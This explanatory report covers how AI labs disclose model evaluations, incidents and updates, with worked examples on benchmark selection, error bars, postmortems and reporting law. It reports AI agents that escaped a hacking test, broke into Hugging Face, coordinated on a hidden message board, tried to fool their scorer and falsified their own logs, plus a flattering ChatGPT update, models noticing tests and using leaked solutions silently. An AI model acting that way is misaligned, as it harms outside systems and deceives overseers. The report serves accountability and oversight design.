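Regulators should not yet prescribe specific tests or the scores that count as safe. OpenAI has already dropped some older security tests because recent models score too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative.

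The deadline for publishing a card should be the day anyone outside the lab can first use the model, whether the lab calls it a preview, an experiment or a full release. Small updates wouldn't need a full card, and a lab could record them as changes to an existing one.

The executive who approves the launch should complete these fields and sign the form before approving it. The form would then be part of the decision, and an auditor could check that it was signed before the release. Labs could still add as much explanation as they liked, but the managers deciding on the launch would have to read the same entries as the public.

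## Evaluation dashboards

A card describes a model at release, but labs keep changing models that people already use. Engineers track the effects on an evaluation dashboard, a regularly updated display of test results across models and versions. A customer with access to the dashboard could see whether the latest version of an assistant had become worse at arithmetic.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A leaderboard ranks models, usually from several developers, by their benchmark scores. A release gate is a rule that blocks a launch if a score is too low. At the lab whose model left out warnings about medicines in its shorter answers, the 200 questions that pharmacists wrote are a benchmark. A rule that no version may launch with a score below 90 percent would be a gate. The dashboard shows every version's score, whether or not a launch depends on it.

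### How a lab produces one score

Suppose the dashboard shows 94 percent for the pharmacists' questions. To produce that figure, the lab had to decide which medicines to cover, what instructions to give the model, and whether to let it search the web. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), for example, reports tests of false statements in which the models had no web access, though the company expected that access would improve some results.

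The lab also had to choose how many times to ask each question and who would grade the answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, lists these choices for each benchmark in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It asks each of the 5,000 questions in HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, once, and each of the 525 questions in HealthBench Professional four times. OpenAI models grade the answers to both, so even an independent tester may rely on a grader made by a company whose models it ranks.

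An automated grader can make errors that don't change the score. Suppose 188 of the 200 answers about medicines are good and 12 are dangerous. The grader wrongly passes 4 of the dangerous answers and wrongly fails 4 of the good ones. The score is still 94 percent, although the grader has missed a third of the dangerous answers. A pharmacist would have to reread a sample of both the passed and the failed answers to find these errors.

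Finally, the lab combines the results, and an average can hide the one that matters to a particular customer. Anthropic tested how well its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, resists instructions that attackers hide in emails and web pages. Attackers who had up to 15 attempts succeeded 7.1 percent of the time overall, according to the company's model report (Anthropic, 2026). The rate was 0.2 percent when the model was writing code but 24.4 percent when it operated a computer through the screen. The 24.4 percent figure is the relevant one for a company that wants the model to fill in web forms.

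### What the public can see

OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025 to report safety results between launches. The hub covered requests for forbidden content, attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards, false statements, and conflicting instructions. Readers could choose a test and compare several models on it. OpenAI said the results represented a subset of its safety tests and promised periodic updates. It evidently updated the hub, because *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, a later tutorial, lists a set of longer conversations missing from the launch version.

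OpenAI's main safety page now links to a different site, OpenAI's *Deployment safety*. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' web pages, recorded the link in June 2026. In late November the new site listed cards and addenda by release, including an addendum for an October 29 update to GPT-6 Luna, so customers can read about quite small updates. But the list does not put scores side by side, so anyone comparing two versions has to open two documents and check that the test conditions match.

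Anthropic launched its Transparency Hub in February 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). At the end of November, the model report there was dated October 2, 2026. The date may not reliably show when the content changed. In May 2026, Anthropic's report was dated February 20 (Anthropic, 2026), so the company had either left the page unchanged for about three months or edited it without updating the date.

The hub summarises a different set of tests for each model, selected by Anthropic. The entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 covers political even-handedness and honesty, the one for Haiku 5.5 covers elections and resistance to attackers, and the one for Opus 5.5 includes conversations about eating disorders. The summaries describe the tests clearly and report both good and bad results. But a reader who wants to compare the three models on elections has to consult their system cards.

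Outsiders already use the hub for accountability. When the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked about training data in a reporting form, Anthropic referred it to the hub. But no outsider decides what the hub must contain.

Google DeepMind disclosed something closer to an internal dashboard in October 2026, when it published figures from the index it uses to track its models' capabilities. In its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, the company found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research by AI. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

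The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression the following month. He told the Financial Times that AI systems helping to build their successors had been a major factor in the Gemini 4 models' quality and faster release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Both statements could be true, since AI could be contributing more while other sources of progress slowed. A capability index can't show whether this happened, because it tracks how good the models are, not why they improved. The lab also chooses which tests the index includes.

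### Moving the number without changing the model

Scores vary from run to run because chat models choose their words partly at random. Suppose the assistant's scores on the pharmacists' questions follow a bell curve with a mean of 94 percent and a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten runs will on average be 1.54 standard deviations, or about 3 points, above the mean, so the lab could publish 97 percent from a real run. Picking the better of just two runs adds about 1 point on average.

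A lab can also give the model several tries at each question. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* card, which compares the model with competitors, explains that the higher of two scores for xAI's Grok models came from majority voting, in which the model answers 64 times and the most common answer counts. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time, and its tries are independent, the majority of 64 will be right about 94 percent of the time. This is a legitimate way to use a model, but a customer who pays for one answer will get the right one only 60 percent of the time.

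Such differences can also disadvantage the company that publishes the comparison. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* reports the model's own results on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad from a single try, while the competitors' results are the best of 32. Google disclosed this in the notes to the comparison, but a leaderboard that copied only the scores would omit it.

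Instructions can even change whether a newer model scores higher or lower than an older one. Anthropic measured how often its models acknowledge other points of view when they discuss politics. Without added instructions, Sonnet 5.5 did so less often than Sonnet 5 (41.4 percent versus 45.7 percent). With the standing instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website, Sonnet 5.5 did so more often (60.2 percent versus 52.9 percent). Anthropic published both comparisons. If it had published only one, readers would have got the wrong idea of how the model behaves in the other setting.

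The software that connects a model to a test can affect the score more than the model or the test does. A company blog post, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the score of OpenAI's model rose from 63 to 99 with a new adapter of this kind. Both scores are correct, but they describe different systems because the adapter changed.

Whether a new model looks better also depends on which measures a dashboard shows. When Anthropic asked Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects, the model gave more right answers than its predecessor and slightly more wrong ones, because it declined to answer less often. A dashboard that showed only right answers would record an improvement, but the new model might be worse for a pharmacist who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

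Google researchers built a benchmark around this kind of difference. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, and reached 100 percent when one success in several tries was enough.

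A lab could truthfully put any of these figures on a dashboard. They can differ even if the model has no hidden weakness. A model that gets each answer right 97 percent of the time, independently, gets four in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. The stricter figure is more useful to a pharmacy chain whose app answers the same question thousands of times a day.

The exam does not show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. Humanity's Last Exam, a better-known set of expert-level questions, used an even stricter filter. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), its creators rejected any question that leading models could answer, and GPT-4o then scored 2.7 percent. Low initial scores on such tests partly reflect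 how the questions were selected.

### The flattering update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, had good evaluation scores, and the scores were genuine. The update was meant to make better use of users' feedback, their saved information and recent data. Among other changes, OpenAI added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI later concluded that the combined changes had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

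The company then ran its usual checks. Offline evaluations, which use prepared questions instead of live users, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. The A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, also looked good. Nobody had explicitly asked the expert testers to look for flattery, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work had not yet produced a test in the release process.

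Managers therefore had to choose between good metrics and the unease of a few testers, and they went with the metrics. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

The A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared, because it partly measured how often users pressed thumbs-up, and the update had trained the model partly to earn those ratings. A good result was likely whether or not the answers were good for users. A psychologist's rating of a sample of conversations, or a test of how the model responds when the user is plainly wrong, might have been an independent measure.

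OpenAI promised to add tests for this flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. Yet the public hub it opened on May 14, twelve days after publishing its full account, had no section on sycophancy. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported new test sets, including one on emotional reliance. A dashboard can't show a problem that nobody measures, and a public dashboard can continue to omit the problem after the lab has recognized it.

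### Leaked questions, chosen entries and models that notice tests

A model may score well because its training data contained the test questions, a problem called contamination. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on about a thousand new problems written to match a popular school mathematics benchmark. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percent on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of a drop. The study is old by the standards of the field, but its method of comparing benchmark scores with scores on new questions of the same difficulty still works.

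Models that use tools can also find answers during a test. Anthropic gave its models programming tasks with solutions they could find, for instance in a newer version of the same software, and measured how often they used those solutions without telling the user. A score from such a test could reflect how well a model searches as much as how well it programs.

Leaderboards also let developers enter many models and publish the best. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would still be about two standard deviations above the average.

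A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models records of tests and of real use and asked them which were tests. Given one record of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing.

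When a model recognises a test, that weakens results such as the low rates of misbehaviour that Apollo Research found in GPT-6 Astra, though it doesn't prove that the model changes its behaviour. No choice of prompts, number of tries or graders will correct for this. The best available check is to compare test results with a sample of real conversations, which only the lab and its customers have.

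### Remedies

Keeping questions secret makes contamination less likely. Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of their prompts, but Google holds the rest and also competes in the exam. There is no sign that Google tilted the results, since a competitor's model came first with 92.4 percent (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). A neutral body would still be a better custodian. Sending questions to a lab's servers also reveals them to the lab, so the custodian would need either a promise that the lab will not keep them or a supply of new questions.

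Letting outsiders choose the metrics would stop a lab from picking the tests it does best on, and might reveal dangers the lab has not thought of. A pharmacists' association would probably have tested for missing warnings before any engineer did. Google is trying something similar with a three-week public contest that offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

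Outsiders can also choose evaluations badly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, and such a test provides little evidence about an agent that works for hours with tools. OpenAI hopes its advice will inform new standards. Labs know a lot about how to run these tests, so standard-setters should listen to them but should not let them decide which results the public sees.

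Error bars would prevent readers from taking small differences seriously. For a score of 94 percent on 200 independent questions, the 95 percent margin of error is about 3.3 points either way, so a rise to 96 percent could easily be chance. The calculation gets harder when a lab repeats questions. Anthropic ran 61 harmful coding requests ten times each, and Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3 percent of the time. The margin is somewhere between about 3 points, if all 610 runs were independent, and about 9 points, if the ten runs of each request always came out the same way and there were really only 61 results.

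*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that on some popular tests, standard errors were more than three times as large when the calculation accounted for related questions as when it treated every question as independent. A standard should therefore require labs to report how they calculated the margin of error as well as the margin itself. The margin also doesn't correct for selection, so if a lab publishes only the best of ten runs, the score is misleading even if its error bar is calculated correctly.

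Registering the plan in advance does deal with selection. Before testing, the lab would give an auditor the questions, settings, grader, number of runs and averaging method, and it must then report every run. Medical researchers register drug trials for much the same reason. The lab should be allowed to repeat a test after an honest mistake, such as the misconfigured health test that OpenAI corrected in September, if it reports the first result and explains what went wrong.

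A dishonest lab could run the test informally, find a favourable setting and only then register it. An auditor could look for this in the log of the software that runs the evaluations, which may contain ten runs when the dashboard shows only one. Engineers need that log to trace a strange score back to the model version and settings that produced it, so the log meets the requirement that the record be one the lab itself needs.

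STREAM (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is an existing standard for reporting evaluations in model reports, starting with tests of chemical and biological dangers. Developers who follow it would explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they graded it, how they tried to bring out the model's full ability, and how people performed on the same tasks. These disclosures would cover most of the choices that affect a score. But STREAM addresses only the clarity of a report, so an outsider would still have to check whether the results are true.

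Repeated runs and expert graders are expensive, so a regulator could begin with a short list of tests that a lab repeats on every released version. The lab would report each score with its margin of error and the number of runs, and mark any score that can block a launch. The list would need updating as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* acknowledged that one standard safety test was no longer useful because recent models scored close to perfect on it.

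Dashboards should also record corrections. In September 2025, Anthropic corrected figures in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, four weeks after publishing the right ones in a later model's card (Anthropic, 2025). During those weeks, readers could find two official results for the same test. If both cards had drawn their figures from one public table with dated changes, Anthropic would have needed to correct only the table.

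Tests cover only the problems someone has thought of, so they could have missed sycophancy in April 2025. OpenAI's warning came from testers' comments that something felt off, which don't fit easily into a dashboard of scores. A lab could record how many people tried each version by hand, how many objected to its release and what the managers decided. An auditor could then read the objections to the versions that were released anyway.

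## Incident postmortems

When a fault that no test covered causes harm, engineers write a postmortem. Other companies and lawyers suing the lab can often learn more from it than from anything else the lab writes.

### What engineers put in a postmortem

Google's handbook for engineers includes a sample postmortem for an imaginary 66-minute outage of a search service for Shakespeare's works. Its main parts are a timeline, the impact, the causes, how staff detected the problem, and a list of repairs that each have an owner. For the update that left out warnings about medicines, the lab's engineers might write:

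- Timeline: the update went out on March 3, pharmacists complained on March 10, and engineers restored the old version on March 11.
- Impact: about 40,000 users asked about combining medicines in that time. In a sample of 500 answers, 15 lacked a necessary warning, which suggests about 1,200 in all.
- Causes: training rewarded short answers, and no release test covered drug warnings.
- Detection: outsiders found the fault after seven days.
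- Repairs: the head of evaluation will add 200 questions from pharmacists to the release tests by March 25.

The postmortem's entry on detection shows whether the lab's monitoring worked. Google advises teams to decide in advance which events require a postmortem, and gives monitoring failure as an example.

Google also wants postmortems to be blameless, which means explaining people's actions by the information and tools they had, without accusing anyone. "The reviewer was careless" would become "the reviewer saw only the test scores, because the release software did not display sample answers". Engineers who expect punishment hide their mistakes, and punishing one reviewer does not fix the software for the next. But a blameless postmortem still has to record who decided what, at least by role, or managers could use the format to hide their own decisions.

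The narrower purpose of an incident notice is to tell people quickly what happened and what they should do. A legal investigation establishes who broke a rule or owes compensation, so it has to assign blame. A company may also keep the findings secret.

### One break-in, several accounts

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of postmortems because the victim, the developer and outside researchers all wrote about it. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from the internet and from one another during a hacking test.

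Hugging Face, the victim, published first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, described a weekend intrusion by AI agents, listed repairs and advised users to replace their access tokens. The company had told the police but did not know whose model was responsible. In late July it published a 23-page postmortem, to which OpenAI contributed. OpenAI's own update at that point was seven bullet points long (Fortune, 2026).

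OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on July 21 that its models were behind the attack. It gave more detail on August 5 at Black Hat, a security conference, and published a technical report on August 26. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, published their own findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outside report was 91, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

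| Account | Who commissioned it | Period covered | What it added | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 16 | Hugging Face | A weekend in July | The first public warning | Whose model it was |
| Hugging Face, late July | Hugging Face, with help from OpenAI | About four and a half days | Code and evidence from the attacked systems | What OpenAI's staff had noticed since May |
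| OpenAI, July 21 | OpenAI | The test and the break-in | That OpenAI's models were responsible | The earlier warnings |
| OpenAI, August 26 | OpenAI, with outside advisers | April to late July | Three earlier warnings | Why staff did not act on them |
| Wijk and colleagues, August 26 | OpenAI asked for it but did not pay | June 26 to July 13 | How many agents took part, and why | OpenAI's safeguards, response and repairs |

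The accounts differ most on how OpenAI found out. In its July notice, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the activity on its own systems, but readers could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the attack. The August report gives the full sequence. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on July 19. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the attacker had used them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, had pieced together much of this from the conference talk.

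They also differ on motive. OpenAI first wrote that the agents had been trying to obtain the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, although the company's summary of the same date acknowledges many agents had found the answers days before. The difference affects the repairs, because hiding the solutions better would not stop an agent that wants to deceive the scorer.

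Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than a million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The researchers were unusually open about the limits of their independence. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the terms of the engagement, and they stated at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important without saying so. They could not run the main model themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read so much material, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained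 entries that agents had falsified, though the cases the researchers found were small and obvious. Future investigators will need logs that the models under investigation cannot alter.

### Three warnings

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble before the break-in. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. On July 11, agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers.

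OpenAI explains that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But the team in May and the responders on June 27 had already identified it. That information did not reach the people who decided whether to restart the tests.

The technical report is blameless in form, since it refers to "on-call response staff" and names no one. But a blameless postmortem should also explain what those staff knew on June 27, which rule they applied, and whether they had the authority to stop the test, and the report does not. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

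No outsider has publicly filled this gap. The late-May warning came before the period that Wijk and colleagues examined. The other two warnings came during that period, but OpenAI's safeguards and investigation were out of scope. The researchers could therefore explain the agents' reasoning in detail but not the decisions of the people running them.

OpenAI's two August documents also differ in wording. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". The difference may be accidental, but a lawyer would notice that "should have" is closer to an admission of fault.

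### Why authors write less

Hugging Face published details of the attack "because the technique matters more than the incident", according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Other companies could use those details to check their own systems for the same weaknesses. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which security officers wrote using what was public by July 27, gives guidance to companies that run AI agents. Anthropic and Meta disclosed within weeks that their models had also broken into real systems during tests.

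A company that publishes a candid postmortem also takes a risk. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the week it published its report, and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. Every warning that OpenAI admits it missed could help someone argue that it was negligent.

American courts often let companies withhold work done to prepare for a lawsuit, so companies have a reason to run investigations through their lawyers. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned the report for business reasons anyway. A report that engineers need is therefore easier for opponents to obtain. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, who interviewed lawyers, investigators and insurers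 about data breaches, found that lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations or to write no report at all.

OpenAI says the security firm CrowdStrike was one of the experts who assisted its outside lawyers. This arrangement is common after a break-in and does not show that OpenAI hid anything. But it means there may be a fuller analysis that engineers and outsiders never see.

### Near misses and accidents in aviation

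In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and nearly hit the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began running it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA's analysts remove names and identifying details, then publish the lessons. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except for accidents and crimes. It also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported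 it within ten days and meets certain other conditions.

Accidents go to a different body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, can demand evidence, and publishes its findings with the companies' names. It determines the probable cause but not who must pay. Airlines and manufacturers contribute engineers to its investigations, but lawyers for the parties do not take part. People suing for damages cannot use the board's conclusions in court, though they can use the facts its investigators collected.

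There is good evidence that legal protection produces more reports. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers could be punished for mistakes they reported, and they filed about 15 reports a year. Denmark then made reporting confidential, stopped punishing honest mistakes, and made it an offence not to report. Controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year after the change. It is harder to show that the reports prevented accidents. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but engines, navigation and training have also improved.

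If AI had a similar system, the team that saw agents on the internet in late May could have sent a confidential report to a body that does not fine labs. An independent board that chose its own dates and questions would have investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR has called for steps in this direction, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data.

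Confidentiality would be harder to maintain than in aviation, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier labs. A description of an unusual model might identify its developer, so the receiving body would have to publish some lessons late or in general terms. Unlike pilots, who mainly fear the regulator, engineers may mainly fear losing their jobs, so they would also need protection from their employers.

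### Reporting deadlines

Labs do have some legal duties to report, and the time they have depends on the place and the harm.

| Rule | When the first report is due | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
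| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | Applies to companies that signed |

Under the EU code, a lab should also provide updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. This schedule suits an investigation better than a single deadline. OpenAI, for example, first gave an incomplete account of the motive and took five more weeks to publish a full report.

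OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20. If each rule had applied from that date, OpenAI's first report would have been due on July 23 in New York, July 25 under the EU code and August 4 in California. OpenAI made a public announcement on July 21, before all three deadlines.

However, California's rule did not apply. Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's emergency services office, told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two require death or bodily injury, caused in one case by a loss of control and in the other by tampering with the model or stealing it. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls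 in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

The fourth comes closest, because agents tried to falsify records of their own actions. But they were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether this counts as deceiving the developer. LawAI, a legal research institute, finds it "far from clear" whether the breach would trigger the reporting duty in California, New York or Illinois. Whether the EU code applies is also uncertain, because the main model was never on sale.

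OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A tougher law could have required a report in July, but it would not have covered the warnings in May and June if it applied only after someone had been harmed. The law would also have to cover near misses, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, even if it does nothing there.

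The public cannot tell how many reports labs have filed. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. From 2027, the emergency services office must publish an annual summary with anonymous, combined figures. New York's reporting requirement has not taken effect, and the EU code does not require labs to publish their incident reports.

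### The lab that finds more looks worse

Combined figures will encourage comparisons between labs, which could be badly misleading. Suppose two labs each have 100 incidents in a year, but one has good monitoring and detects 80 while the other detects only 20. If both report everything they find, the better-monitored lab will appear to have four times as many incidents, even though the other has 80 undetected incidents that nobody is fixing.

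Incident counts can also mislead about progress. If a lab cuts its true incidents from 100 to 80 and raises its detection rate from 60 to 80 percent, its reported total rises from 60 to 64. Similarly, the increase in Danish aviation reports from 15 to 900 does not show that flying became 60 times more dangerous.

A customer who chooses the lab with fewer incident reports rewards poor monitoring. The lab that detects 80 incidents could match its rival's lower count by switching off some alerts, without spending money or making a false statement.

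Labs can also choose what counts as one incident. OpenAI treats the break-in as a single incident with "relevant activity" beforehand. But it had opened a separate security incident on July 5, and it reported that agents also got into four accounts on four other services. A regulator could reasonably count one incident, two or six. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports about 17,600 recovered agent actions, but that count is no better as a measure of severity.

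### Making the counts and the promises useful

Severity levels would help if a regulator defined them by facts that others can check. Level 1 could cover faults that stayed inside a test; level 2, faults that crossed a boundary the lab had set; level 3, faults that affected an outside person or system; and level 4, faults that caused death, serious injury or very large losses. The unauthorised internet access in May would have been at least level 2, regardless of how the on-call staff judged it. Auditors should sample incidents labelled level 1, as they should with changes labelled minor.

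OpenAI is developing its own severity levels, with triggers such as attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. It should publish them, because outsiders need to know the rules to judge whether staff escalated an alert correctly.

Regulators would have to reduce penalties sharply for labs that report their own incidents. Suppose the fine for an incident is $1 million and outsiders have a 20 percent chance of discovering it. Staying silent costs a lab $200,000 on average. If the regulator halves the fine for labs that come forward, reporting costs $500,000, and a lab that thinks only about money will keep quiet. The regulator has to cut the fine below $200,000 or punish concealment separately. Waiving the penalty altogether, as the FAA does, is simpler. The waiver should not cover deliberate violations or incidents that seriously hurt people, and it should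 not prevent victims from claiming compensation.

Outside reports can help estimate how many incidents a lab misses. Suppose customers and researchers independently find 10 incidents at each of the two labs. The first lab had already recorded 8 of its 10, which suggests that it detects about 80 percent of its incidents, so its 80 reports imply a true total of about 100. The second had recorded 2 of its 10, which suggests a detection rate of about 20 percent, so its 20 reports also imply about 100. These estimates are rough because they rest on so few cases, with 95 percent ranges of about 82 to 180 for the first lab and 36 to 800 for the second. The estimates will be too low if insiders and outsiders mostly notice the same conspicuous failures.

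Outsiders already collect some of these reports. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. The AI Incident Database gathers press coverage, and members of the public can report incidents to California under SB 53. Press coverage that repeats a company's announcement is not an independent check on it. Hugging Face's own logs did provide an independent check, because they recorded an attack that OpenAI had not yet noticed. Outsiders will miss most incidents that never leave a lab, so an auditor has to look for those in the lab's alerts and staff complaints.

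A regulator could also separate facts from analysis, as American law does for air accidents. The lab would publish the dates, the severity level, who was affected, who detected the problem, and any earlier warnings. Victims could use these facts in court. Engineers' opinions about causes would go to an auditor or investigator, but this would do little to protect the engineers unless a new law kept those opinions out of lawsuits.

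The lab should publish the status of each repair until it is complete. The NTSB publishes the status of each of its recommendations, including those the recipient has refused to carry out. OpenAI's plan for improving its incident response has no completion dates, and a promise to "strengthen" a process is hard to check. One commitment in its summary is much better because an auditor could test it from the alert log. When a monitoring system raises one of its most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If there were 12 such alerts in a quarter, and staff showed 8 to be false in time, paused the activity after 3, and let it continue for two hours after 1, the auditor would know to ask about the alert where the activity continued.

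## Change management for model updates

A postmortem can trace a fault to its cause only if somebody recorded what changed and when. Change management is the set of rules for proposing, testing, approving, recording and reversing changes to a live system. At an AI lab, these rules have to cover a product that may change every week under the same name.

### What can change behind one name

Several things determine the answer that a customer gets from a named model, and the lab can change any of them:

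- the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training (a lab can train them further, or store them less precisely to save money, which is called quantisation)
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that the lab puts before each conversation
- the default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model works on an answer unless the user chooses otherwise
- the safety filters, which block some requests and answers
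- the tools that the model can use, such as web search
- the inference software, which runs the model on the lab's chips

The lab whose assistant left out drug warnings had trained the model to answer briefly. One line in the system prompt might have had much the same effect, and users would have noticed no difference. But engineers can delete a line in minutes, while OpenAI needed about 24 hours to replace its flattering model with the older version.

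A version number lets a customer tell whether two answers came from the same model. Release notes give the lab's description of what it changed. An approval record shows who allowed the change and on what evidence. A lab can have one of these without the others. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users on the social network X got a version of Grok with a modified system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. A rule that nobody can change the prompt without a second person's recorded approval might have stopped an employee acting alone, whereas release notes would not have.

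### Three changes to Claude Code

On April 23, 2026, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about declining quality in Claude Code, its programming tool, to three changes in the software around the model. The weights had not changed, and the faults did not affect the API, through which developers send requests directly to the model.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change inside the product and later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium, and some complained that the tool felt less intelligent. The company decided it had made the wrong tradeoff and restored the high default on April 7.

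On March 26, engineers tried to make it cheaper and faster to resume a session that had been idle for over an hour. They meant to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug caused the deletion to repeat at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and employees' own use of the tool. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause. They fixed it on April 10.

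Anthropic described idle sessions as a corner case, but Willison, an independent developer, had 11 open when he read the postmortem and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. A tester who always starts a fresh session would miss the conditions in which some customers do most of their work.

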